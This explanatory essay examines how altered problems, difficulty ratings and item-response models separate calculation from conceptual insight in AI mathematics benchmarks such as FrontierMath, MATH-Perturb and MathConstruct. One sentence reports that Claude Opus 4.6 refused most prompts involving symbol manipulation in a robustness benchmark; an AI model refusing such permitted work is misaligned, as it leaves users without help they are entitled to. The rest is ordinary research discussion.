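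Renaming lowered the 18 models' accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of name, and rewriting lowered it by about 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 78.4% of the originals, 72.8% of the versions with misleading names and 63.5% of the rewrites. Hao and colleagues conclude that strong models struggle mainly with carrying a proof plan over to a new setting.

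A rewrite can keep the plan and still make the calculation worse, however. One original asks for the best proportions of a buoy with a fixed surface area, and the ratio of height to radius turns out to be 2√5/5. In the rewrite, the same five steps lead to

15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0

where t is the ratio, and the solver has to find that the only positive root is about 1.552.

The researchers checked whether the rewrites were harder by asking another model to compare each one with its original, without seeing any test results. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as unchanged. On the unchanged pairs, the average score fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, while the worst kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points. The models lost about 16% of their original score on these pairs, compared with about 35% on the full set, so added difficulty probably accounts for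 much of the full drop. The evidence that models also fail to transfer the plan is largely the small remaining difference between rewriting and renaming, and a test in which the opening of an expert solution helped four models recover from renaming but had no clear effect on rewrites.

The researchers also calculated the share of solved problems that a model failed after they were changed. Across all models, this share was 57% for rewrites and 34% for renaming. Chance accounts for part of both figures. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would fail about half of the ones it had solved if it tried them again unchanged.

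### One construction for every size

Changing a problem's parameters can show whether a solver has a general method. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) takes 121 olympiad-level problems that ask for an object, such as a matrix or a colouring, and varies their parameters to produce 455 versions. A program checks the object, so guessing a number is not enough. For a problem from the 2022 IMO, another benchmark accepts the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, whereas *MathConstruct* requires a grid that attains this value.

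One of the problems asks for an n × n matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3, which means that every row is a linear combination of the same three vectors. Writing (i − j)² in row i and column j solves it. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every row combines (1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 3, …) and (1, 4, 9, …). The same formula works for every n, so a larger matrix only takes more writing.

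The best model in the original tests, o3-mini, had an average accuracy of 60.5% but solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. Balunović and colleagues contrast this with people, who can often solve every version once they have solved the problem. But execution errors could produce the same gap. With about 3.8 versions per problem, a solver that had a general construction for 70% of the problems, and wrote out each version of those correctly 87% of the time, would have an average accuracy of about 61% and solve every version of about 41% of the problems. If o3-mini had an independent 60.5% chance on every version, it would have solved every version of only about 15% of the problems. Its successes were concentrated on particular problems, as you would expect if it often had a general method.

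In a separate test of ten problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was almost always right on trivially small versions, but its accuracy fell as the required answer became longer.

### Training on one method and testing another

These experiments tested models whose training data is mostly unknown. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, controlled part of the training themselves. They wrote 40 templates that generate problems with known answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sets of 1,000 problems. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They then tested three kinds of generalisation:

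- **Exploratory generalisation** means using the same method on more complex cases. The model trained on the two easiest levels of a problem type, and the researchers tested it on the third.
- **Compositional generalisation** means combining two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, it practised finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
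- **Transformative generalisation** means switching to a different method because the practised one fails or becomes unmanageable.

Exploratory generalisation improved the most, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, training added 61 points at the practised levels and 53 at the harder one. In geometry, it added 31 and 8 points respectively. Accuracy on greatest common divisors at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4. On compositional problems, the model usually gained only a few points, although practice had greatly improved some of the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%.

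The transformative problems come closest to testing for a missing idea. One practice problem is to solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. If a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a fraction in lowest terms as a root, the numerator divides the constant term and the denominator divides the leading coefficient. A solver can therefore list the possible fractions and try them, which leads to 5, 3 and −4/9. The test problem is

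x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

Here the only possible rational roots are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵ with roots 8 and −4, and both give x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), about 0.196.

After training, accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. The low accuracy is not surprising, because reinforcement learning can reward the substitution only if the model sometimes tries it. Practising one method did not lead this small model to another, but the result does not show whether a larger model can already use the second method.

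Before training, the model could already solve 70% of the transformative problems on matrix rank. Training on problems that the familiar method solves raised its score on those problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the transformative ones by 30 points.

### Stating a definition and using it

A solver can also fail to apply a concept that it can state correctly. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind exercises from a Chinese algebra textbook that it had got wrong through conceptual errors. In most cases, it gave a correct definition. One exercise involved the rational root theorem with the numerator and denominator swapped. GPT-4o recalled the theorem correctly but judged the exercise as if they had not been swapped.

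Gao and colleagues generated 1,110 multiple-choice quizzes from the textbook's definitions and theorems. They counted a quiz as reliably solved only if a model answered correctly with the options in their original order and in three other orders. Under this rule, Qwen2-Math-7B's score fell from 74.3% to 45.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 44.8% to 20.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to shallow heuristics.

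The rule would lower the score of any model that sometimes answers inconsistently. A model that is right 74.3% of the time would get four independent attempts all right only 30% of the time. When the researchers combined several attempts into one answer, which removes much of this variation, Qwen2-Math-7B fell only from 87.0% to 76.0%. Llama 3 8B still fell from 70.9% to 46.8%, so the order of the options probably did affect it. The quizzes are therefore better evidence that small models have unreliable knowledge than that models in general know definitions but can't use them. GPT-4o's failure on the swapped theorem illustrates that gap more directly, but the researchers give no exact count of such cases.

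### What else can lower the score

A drop on a changed problem can come from a longer calculation, from contamination of the original or from a missing concept. Different controls help to tell these apart:

| Control | Longer calculation | Contaminated original | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers but keep them about as large | Little or no drop | The drop already appears | Little or no drop |
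| Start from problems newer than the model's training data | The drop remains | The drop disappears | The drop remains |
| Provide a calculator that cannot run a search | The drop shrinks | The drop remains | The drop remains |

MATH-Perturb contains a case of contamination. Huang and colleagues used problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from the training part but only 5% of those from the test part. On the simple versions, it solved 7% and 8% respectively. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared after a small change, as one would expect if it had memorised solutions.

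o1-mini shows no such pattern. It did equally well on the originals and their simple versions, and its scores on hard versions were similar for the two parts (79% and 77%). Memorised answers therefore do not explain its drop on the hard versions. It may have memorised methods, but a remembered method that works on new numbers is useful background knowledge.

Rewording a problem is a weaker control, because a model could still recognise the problem and recall its solution. When Balunović and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase their problems, the scores of the 12 models they tested hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that the models depended on the exact wording.

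A longer calculation can lower accuracy even if the model makes no arithmetic slips. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, which a standard elimination procedure solves. From the easiest level to the seventh, the share of reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. The calculations it still did became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have avoided the work on large matrices, so checking its arithmetic would not have revealed why it failed.

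None of these studies uses all the controls. MATH-Perturb includes simple versions but no calculator, and many of its hard versions take more work to solve than the originals. PutnamGAP has pairs of similar difficulty, but the original plan still works on its rewrites. Even if accuracy still dropped with every control in place, the cause could be carelessness. A model that gives 6 as the minimum of x + 9/x when x must be at least 4 may know that the expression increases beyond 3, and an experimenter can ask it directly. If it does know, it had the concept but did not check whether its rule applied.

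### Models of 2026

The strongest models of 2026 handle many changes in presentation well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Qwen3-30B, an open model. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

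Typing errors did more damage. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that they lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 with thinking turned on by an average of 14.7 points across several tasks, and that school mathematics was the most vulnerable. Some of these errors may have removed information that the model needed. For *MathAdv* (2026), which tests formal proofs, experts reformulated theorems without changing the underlying mathematics. Most of the theorem-proving models proved more theorems only in the original version than only in the new one, although these numbers were small.

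Hao and colleagues also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of their problems. New settings still lowered its accuracy, from 56.6% to 32.9% on 76 rewrites, and garbled names lowered it by 11.8 points. The researchers did not match the difficulty of these rewrites, so longer calculations may again explain part of the drop.

In all four of these tests, the original method remains valid. The hard versions in MATH-Perturb make it fail, but nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on them. The newest model in OMEGA is o4-mini, from April 2025, and the latest score reported for MathConstruct is GPT-5's average of 82.0%, from September 2025. Given its results on FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra would probably solve nearly all of MATH-Perturb's 279 hard versions. Researchers would have to alter much harder problems to find out whether such a model still applies familiar methods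 too readily.

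## Rating problems by the source of their difficulty

Experiments with hints, tools and altered problems take a lot of work. It is easier to rate each unaltered problem for how much calculation, knowledge and invention it needs, and check which ratings correlate with failure. The conclusions are reliable only if the ratings are accurate.

### FrontierMath's three ratings

When Epoch AI built Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, it asked authors to rate their own problems from 1 to 5 for background knowledge, precision and creativity. The precision rating, which covers how exactly the solver must carry out the solution, is close to computational difficulty, and the creativity rating is close to conceptual difficulty. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compares the ratings with the results of a Google model that solved 29% of the problems in these tiers:

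| Rating | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

A negative correlation means Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship. All three correlations are weak. If they are ordinary (Pearson) correlations and the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, Deep Think's success rate is about 11 percentage points lower for each extra point in the precision rating and about 4 percentage points lower for each extra point in the creativity rating.

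Epoch AI found the same pattern in most of the models it had evaluated. It concluded that better knowledge and more precise execution best explain Deep Think's progress on the benchmark. The correlations support this only indirectly, because they describe the problems Deep Think failed, not those it solved that earlier models could not. Comparing the ratings of newly solved problems with those of unsolved ones would be a better test.

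The weak correlation for creativity suggests that a need for new ideas hardly affects Deep Think's performance on FrontierMath, which could be true if few of the problems need an idea that the model cannot find. The same is hard to believe of the model in general, since it produced no valid solution in ten attempts at Turbo the snail, a problem that needs an idea and almost nothing else.

Another possibility is that the model looked up or remembered what the author expected it to invent. Epoch AI calls background knowledge and creativity "somewhat fungible" for this reason. One contributor believed a formula his problem relied on was not in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. An author in this position might reasonably give a problem a high creativity rating that is wrong for a solver with a better memory.

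The ratings may also be noisy. Epoch AI attributes the low correlations partly to the difficulty of standardising such concepts, and two authors could easily give the same problem different creativity ratings, such as 3 and 5.

### How noise weakens a correlation

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the problems. It is also the correlation to expect between two equally good raters working independently. Random errors in the ratings shrink a correlation as follows:

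observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose that background, precision and creativity all have a true correlation of −0.30 with success. The observed correlation then depends on how reliably people can rate each of them:

| Reliability | Square root | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | −0.30 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
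| 0.09 | 0.3 | −0.09 |

For noise alone to produce the observed figures, the precision ratings would need a reliability of 0.64 and the creativity ratings only 0.09. Two people rating creativity would then hardly agree, which seems too pessimistic. However, with about 300 problems, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.11. Creativity ratings with a reliability of 0.36 would give a correlation of −0.18 on average, which could come out as −0.09 by chance. A second set of ratings from other mathematicians would show how much of the gap is noise.

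Errors in the benchmark also add noise to the success rate. When FrontierMath was announced, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The 2025 correlations come from the uncorrected version, in which a model could solve a problem and get no credit because the official answer was wrong. If problem writers made more mistakes on problems with intricate calculations, those errors would have made precision look like a bigger obstacle for the model than it was.

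Repeating the analysis with the newest models would not help much, because they fail too rarely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, and scores have risen since.

### One number for a whole problem

Most difficulty labels are a single number. The best-known one for olympiads is Evan Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025), which rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. A 25 is a medium problem, suitable as the second of the three problems on each day of the IMO. A 40 is too hard for that position, and a 50 is "brutal", meaning that perhaps fewer than five contestants would solve it.

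Calculation, knowledge and ideas can all raise a problem's rating. Chen lists ratings for standard techniques, so a problem that is very easy with projective geometry but has no simple solution without it gets about 15. He also counts the details of a solution, and a long but routine calculation can lead to a high rating. Problem 4 of the 2012 IMO has no deep idea, but he gives it 15 because the solver has to work through many cases where it is easy to go wrong. The Turbo the snail problem involves almost no calculation and gets 35. Ratings of 55 and 60 usually go to problems whose solutions are too long for a 4.5-hour exam.

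Problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO are both rated 40. In problem 2, contestants had to find every function f with f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy), and many spent hours on substitutions that didn't help. Problem 3 is about a hunter chasing a rabbit. Chen solved it without paper, and he says that few details remain once the solver has the main idea. The average score was 2.304 out of 7 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen attributes the gap to generous marking on problem 2 and to the time contestants spent on it, which left less for problem 3. Contest statistics are more objective than ratings, but they also depend on the marking scheme and the time limit.

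A rating also depends on whether the rater solved the problem. Another rater, who explains their method in *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, rated problems they had solved an average of 4.5 points lower than Chen did, and problems they had not solved an average of 6.7 points higher. This 11.2-point difference is more than two steps on the scale. It could arise because a problem looks easier once you know the idea, or because the rater's strengths determined which problems they solved.

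In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) complains that his scale set off endless arguments among students, and recommends that the more advanced ones ask "what makes this problem difficult?" instead of picking a number.

A single scale can still give a useful rough ordering. Epoch AI merged MOHS with a ten-point scale from Art of Problem Solving and found in 2025 that publicly available models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5. The best score at level 6 was 69%, and no model solved a problem at level 9. But the problems up to level 6 are from the AIME, which checks only answers, and those from level 7 up are from the USAMO and IMO, which require proofs. Some of the decline at higher levels may therefore come from stricter marking. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, the source of the ten-point scale, warns that many of its ratings are not directly comparable because the contests have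 different rules.

### Splitting difficulty into parts

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published a way to estimate how much each source of difficulty contributes, using solvers' results instead of a rater's overall impression. His linear logistic test model builds on the Rasch model, which gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

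exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

It is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Fischer added the assumption that the difficulty of problem i is a weighted sum:

b_i = Σ_k q_ik η_k + c

Here q_ik describes how much problem i requires operation k, η_k is the difficulty of that operation, and c is a constant. A researcher chooses the q_ik by analysing the problems, then estimates the η_k from the results. In *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, for example, q_ik is the number of times a solution to problem i uses operation k.

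This hypothetical example has four problems and two features, a long calculation and a new idea. The calculation adds 1 to a problem's difficulty, the idea adds 2, and c is −1. The last column gives the chance of success for a solver of ability 1.

| Problem | Long calculation | New idea | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 88% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
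| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |

In practice, the researcher works backwards from the results. The difference between B and A shows that the calculation adds 1, and the difference between C and A shows that the idea adds 2. The model then predicts a difficulty of −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 for problem D. If D's difficulty turned out to be 3.5, the effects of the two features would not simply add up, perhaps because a solver who has just struggled to find an idea makes more mistakes in the calculation that follows.

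If the two features always occur together, so that the test has two problems like A, two like D, and none like B or C, the results show only that the calculation and the idea together add 3 to the difficulty. They could add 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 respectively, and the fit to the four problems would be equally good. But a new problem with a long calculation and no new idea would then have a difficulty of 0, 2 or −1, and the same solver's chance of success would be 73%, 27% or 88%. Testing more solvers or adding more problems like A and D would not show which is right. Separating the two effects requires some problems with only one of the features, such as Turbo the snail or a long multiplication.

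A milder version of this issue could affect the FrontierMath correlations, which consider each rating separately. If problem writers tended to include less calculation in their most creative problems, this would have partly offset the difficulty added by creativity, making creativity seem to matter less than it did. Fitting all three ratings together could correct for this, provided they aren't too strongly correlated with one another.

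### Does the model fit real tests?

Fischer's model works best when researchers write the problems to suit it. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, generated number series from five operations, such as recognising two interleaved sequences or a pattern in the increments. The series

2, 15, 4, 17, 7, 19, 11, 21, 16, …

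requires both. One sequence is 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, with increments that grow by 1, and the other is 15, 17, 19, 21, so the next two numbers are 23 and 22. The arithmetic is easy, so most of the difficulty should come from finding the pattern. All five operations helped to predict how hard people found the series.

Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, note that the standard statistical test almost always rejects Fischer's model in favour of the Rasch model, which lets every problem have its own difficulty. Researchers therefore tend to report the correlation between the difficulties that the two models give. But a model with several adjustable weights can reach a high correlation by accident when there are few questions. For a reading test with 17 questions, a model with five weights, one for each operation chosen by experts, gave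 a correlation of 0.72. When Baghaei and Hohensinn replaced the experts' table of operations with random zeros and ones, the correlation still averaged about 0.54, and about one random table in twenty exceeded roughly 0.77. The experts' table for a listening test did better, with a correlation of 0.85 against an average of about 0.50 for random tables.

Fischer's model gives each solver only one ability, which is its more serious limitation for comparing AI models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that the model cannot produce ability profiles. Two solvers with the same total score on the same problems get the same ability, and so the same predicted chance of solving each problem. The model therefore cannot show that one is better at calculation and the other at finding ideas. The weights η_k are also the same for every solver,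 although a long calculation adds much less difficulty for a solver that can run Python.

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the single ability with a set of separate skills. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one called DINA, in which each solver either has or lacks each skill. A solver with all the skills a problem requires gets it right unless it slips, and any other solver has to guess. This can represent solvers with opposite strengths, but someone still has to decide which skills each problem requires. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses a language model for this, prompted to act as an experienced assessor of mathematics education. That saves a great deal of work, but the labels may describe the labelling model's solution rather than the tested model's. For example, one solution to the rotated parabola problem requires solving a quartic,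 and another requires noticing a symmetry.

### Counting the steps a model writes

Some researchers measure difficulty by the length of a model's reasoning instead of by human ratings. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), five reasoning models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But the link between length and difficulty can depend on what a model was trained on. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on problems whose complexity the researchers could control exactly. Length tracked complexity somewhat on problems close to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure.

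Models can also write less on problems they find hard. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed that a linear formula could estimate a problem's human difficulty rating from a model's internal state before it began its answer. They then altered parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make easy problems register as harder. On problems rated 3, its average answer shrank from 809 tokens to 692, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early. A follow-up test makes this interpretation less certain, because altering the model in the opposite direction also shortened its answers, by 108 tokens. A Llama model wrote 267 more tokens when the researchers made problems register as harder.

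*Thinking Past the Answer* measures a problem's difficulty by its minimum reasoning budget, the number of reasoning steps a model takes before its first correct answer. To find it, the researchers let the model write out its full reasoning and split it into steps at the line breaks. They then cut the reasoning off after each step, starting from no reasoning at all, and added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3 wrote 372.5 steps on average but had a correct answer after 29.9. Stopping it at its first correct answer every time would have raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%, because it often reached the right answer and later abandoned it.

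Stopping the model at that point would require already knowing the answer, and some of the early correct answers may be lucky. A solver that picked a random number from 0 to 999 after each of 372 steps would hit the right one at least once about 31% of the time. A model's successive answers are not random or independent, so this figure is only a reason to check for luck, not an estimate of it. *Thinking Past the Answer* gives one argument against luck. Lucky hits should be more common when models choose from a list, but on benchmarks with images, models abandoned correct answers less often when they chose from a list (11%) than when they had to write their own (24%).

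In a test with one image-reading model, the budget ranked problems in much the same order when the researchers changed the random seed, the wording of the added sentence or the program that extracted the answers. The budget is therefore fairly stable, but it does not separate the two kinds of difficulty. Thirty steps could be a long calculation or several bad ideas before a good one. A budget of zero, which Qwen3 had on a quarter of the AIME problems, gives even less information about the source of difficulty.

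### Comparing automatic measures with human ratings

Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, checked several automatic measures against human difficulty levels. They gave six models 1,000 problems from each of two competition benchmarks, HARP and Omni-MATH, whose levels come from the Art of Problem Solving scale. For each solution, they recorded its length, whether it was correct, and the probability that the model had given to its least likely token, as a sign of uncertainty. The following table gives the share of the variation in human levels that these measures explain, after an adjustment for the number of measures:

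| Measure | HARP | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Whether the solution is correct | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Length of the problem statement | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| All measures together | 30.2% | 18.4% |

Solution length was a better predictor of the human-assigned difficulty level than the correctness of the model's answer. On Omni-MATH, however, the length of the problem statement was a better predictor than either, though it is weak evidence about how a model works. All the measures combined left most of the variation in difficulty level unexplained.

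The researchers then tried 360 Putnam problems, for which they also had contestants' scores. The human levels' correlations with solution length and token probability both fell below 0.10, while their correlation with contestants' scores was 0.80. The models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels.

This contrast probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. All the Putnam problems are at levels 7 to 9, which leaves little variation for any measure to explain. The Art of Problem Solving scale also rates groups of problems within a contest. If the levels follow the order of the problems, contestants would score lower at higher levels partly because they run out of time for the later problems, as Chen suspects happened at the 2017 IMO. In addition, the solutions were judged by a language model that agrees with human graders only 86% of the time. None of the six models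 tested was a reasoning model.

Helzerman and colleagues also trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to predict the level from the text of a problem and a human solution. It chose the exact level for 42–57% of problems from the benchmark it had trained on but only 29–37% from the other benchmark. "Level 5" may therefore mean somewhat different things in the two benchmarks, even though both use the same scale. The researchers recommend replacing the single level with separate labels for procedural effort, uncertainty and conceptual depth. These labels would resemble FrontierMath's three ratings and would need the same checks for agreement between raters and overlap between labels.

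## Correct final answers reached without the intended idea

A difficulty rating describes the solution the problem's author had in mind. A solver may take another route and still get the point on a benchmark that grades only the final answer. FrontierMath's creativity ratings correlate weakly with failure, perhaps partly because models can often avoid the creative step by calculation or recall.

### A quadruple integral for the hexagon

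In 2025, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a high-school contest, included this problem: if two points are chosen at random inside a regular hexagon, what is the probability that the line through them crosses a pair of opposite edges?

The reference solution, as Epoch AI describes it in its evaluation of Grok 4, answers a similar question for triangles, uses the result for rectangles, and then moves on to the hexagon. The steps can go like this:

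- **Triangle.** The line through two random points crosses two sides of the triangle and misses the third. Stretching can turn any triangle into an equilateral one, and it keeps lines straight and random points evenly spread. The line therefore misses each side with probability 1/3, whatever the triangle's shape.
- **Rectangle.** If the line crosses the two sides that meet at a given corner, both points lie in the half of the rectangle that a diagonal cuts off at that corner. Both points land there with probability 1/4, and the line then misses the diagonal with probability 1/3. The four corners together account for 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. The other 2/3 belongs to lines that cross opposite sides. Since stretching can turn the rectangle into a square, each of the two pairs gets 1/3.
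- **Hexagon.** Two opposite edges of the hexagon are also opposite sides of a rectangle that fills 2/3 of its area. A line that crosses both edges stays in this rectangle while it is inside the hexagon, so both points must lie there. The probability is 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27, and the three pairs of opposite edges make 4/9.

Grok 4 was the first model MathArena tested that solved the problem, and it did so without the intended idea. It placed the hexagon in a coordinate plane, described each possible line by the four coordinates of two points, and used a quadruple integral to find the required volume in the resulting four-dimensional space.

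Epoch AI does not think this is a bad solution: "Grinds are good, if you can get them." People developed coordinates and calculus partly to replace subtle geometric arguments with something more rigorous and repeatable. A contestant would probably run out of time, but a model does not have that problem. A correct integral also proves the answer as well as the triangle argument does.

The triangles are more useful for the next question, though. The line through the two points crosses two neighbouring edges only if both points lie in the triangle that these edges span, which has a sixth of the hexagon's area. There are six such triangles, so the probability is 6 × 1/36 × 1/3 = 1/18. Someone who had only the integral would have to set up a new one.

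Models chose coordinates on easy problems too. In one 2025 AIME problem, a shaded heptagon can be split into three pieces with the same areas as the three pieces that make up a triangle, so a solver needs only the triangle's area. All the leading models of the time instead worked out coordinates for the heptagon's corners and applied the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from those coordinates.

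This kind of substitution works only if the solver can set up the calculation. In a problem from a practice AIME, someone cuts a cardboard triangle into six pieces, turns three of them over and reassembles all six into a triangle with a hexagonal hole. The reference solution uses standard geometry to get five equations and then solves them, which isn't especially conceptual. Yet by mid-2025 this was one of only 4 problems, out of 105 in three sets of contests, that no model had solved. Epoch AI's explanation is that finding the coordinates after the pieces have moved takes a very long computation. It expected larger models to get through it in the same way.

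Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think relied less on coordinates. It was the first model that Epoch AI saw solve the rotated parabola problem by observing that a rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin. On the only geometry problem at the 2025 IMO, OpenAI's gold-medal model worked entirely in coordinates, while Google's mostly used more abstract arguments, several of them about quadrilaterals whose corners lie on a circle. Google may have trained its model on output from AlphaGeometry, a specialised system that does not use coordinates, but Epoch AI had no confirmation of this. Epoch AI found no comparable change outside geometry, so the shift away from calculation may be limited to that subject.

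### Guessing a formula from small cases

Evaluating an integral proves the answer, but some calculations only suggest one. Epoch AI's example is a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem, which arose from a slip in the original submission. To solve it, a model has to recognise that the problem describes the stack-sorting map and concerns descents, then recall or rederive a formula that Colin Defant published in 2020.

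A stack is a pile from which a program can remove only the top item. To stack-sort a list of numbers, the program reads it from left to right. Before putting a number on the stack, it moves every smaller number already there to the output. At the end, it moves the remaining numbers to the output, starting from the top. The list 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 becomes 3, 2, 4, 1, 5. A descent is a place where a smaller number immediately follows a larger one, so the result has two descents, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 1.

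A simpler question about the same map shows how a solver can guess instead of deriving. If the list contains the numbers from 1 to n in some order, how many descents can be left after one round of stack-sorting? A short program can try every order for small n, including all 5,040 orders for n = 7:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most descents left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

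The obvious guess is (n − 1)/2, rounded down. If a benchmark asked about n = 1,001, this guess would give the correct answer, 500.

To see why, look at what happens to the largest number, n. All the numbers before it leave the stack before n goes on, and all the numbers after it pass through on top of n. The output is therefore the sorted first part, the sorted second part, and finally n. The only new descent that can appear is where the two parts meet. If the parts contain a and b numbers and each obeys the rule, the total is at most

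(a − 1)/2 + (b − 1)/2 + 1 = (n − 1)/2

because a + b = n − 1. (If one part is empty, the total is lower.) Longer lists built like 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 reach this limit. The argument needs one observation about the largest number, and a solver who has only the table can do without it.

Deep Think found Defant's formula only when it calculated the quantity for small n and extrapolated. Epoch AI was impressed by the computation but noted that this approach avoids a deeper understanding of the subject. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved the problem, but no model solved it every time.

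Extrapolation can fail without warning. The chords between points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. A solver can reduce this risk by guessing a pattern from some of the cases and checking it on the others. This doesn't prove the answer, but final-answer benchmarks don't require a proof.

A solver with code could treat the hexagon problem in much the same way, by sampling a million random pairs of points. This would usually estimate the probability to within 0.001, and 4/9 is the only fraction in that range with a denominator of 50 or less.

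### Remembering the formula

The stack-sorting problem is easier to solve if you already know the formula. In one transcript, Deep Think stated the formula correctly but credited it to a 2000 paper by Mireille Bousquet-Mélou that does not contain it. When questioned, it named the right paper but gave the wrong journal and two broken links. Deep Think had web search, but these mistakes look more like imperfect memory than the result of a search. Either way, it could use the formula without correctly identifying its source or proving it.

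This is an example of what Epoch AI means by background knowledge taking the place of creativity. The techniques for a FrontierMath problem often appear somewhere in the literature, even if the problem's author does not realise it, so a well-read solver has less to invent.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in FrontierMath's top tier that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a preliminary analysis suggested the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed.

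A model that relies on memory still has to recognise which known result applies. The stack-sorting problem describes the map without naming it, so the model must match an unfamiliar description to a known object. Making this match is a smaller conceptual step than deriving the formula, but many people would miss it. Epoch AI adds that most human mathematical reasoning may well be of this kind.

Sometimes the intended solution is itself a known argument. Deep Think solved a top-tier problem by the mathematician Jonathan Novak that no other developer's model had solved. Novak explained that the problem belongs to a large class of limits in random matrix theory that can all be handled with essentially the same argument, and that Deep Think's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. Although Deep Think used the intended idea, its success is evidence of knowledge and execution more than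 of invention.

Another mathematician, Dan Romik, gave Deep Think two problems of his own in the style of the top tier. The model solved the first by connecting it to known techniques and applying them heuristically. It failed on the second, which Romik thought needed more original thinking. These results fit Epoch AI's account, but o3-mini, an older and generally weaker model, had already solved the second problem. One problem of each kind is too few to conclude much more.

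### Turbo the snail and the answer 3

In all these cases, the method at least leads to the answer, but on the Turbo the snail problem, models gave the right answer with a method that does not work. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten attempts. In each of those four, it proposed walking down two neighbouring columns to find their monsters, then argued in general terms that some third route must succeed, without saying what the route was.

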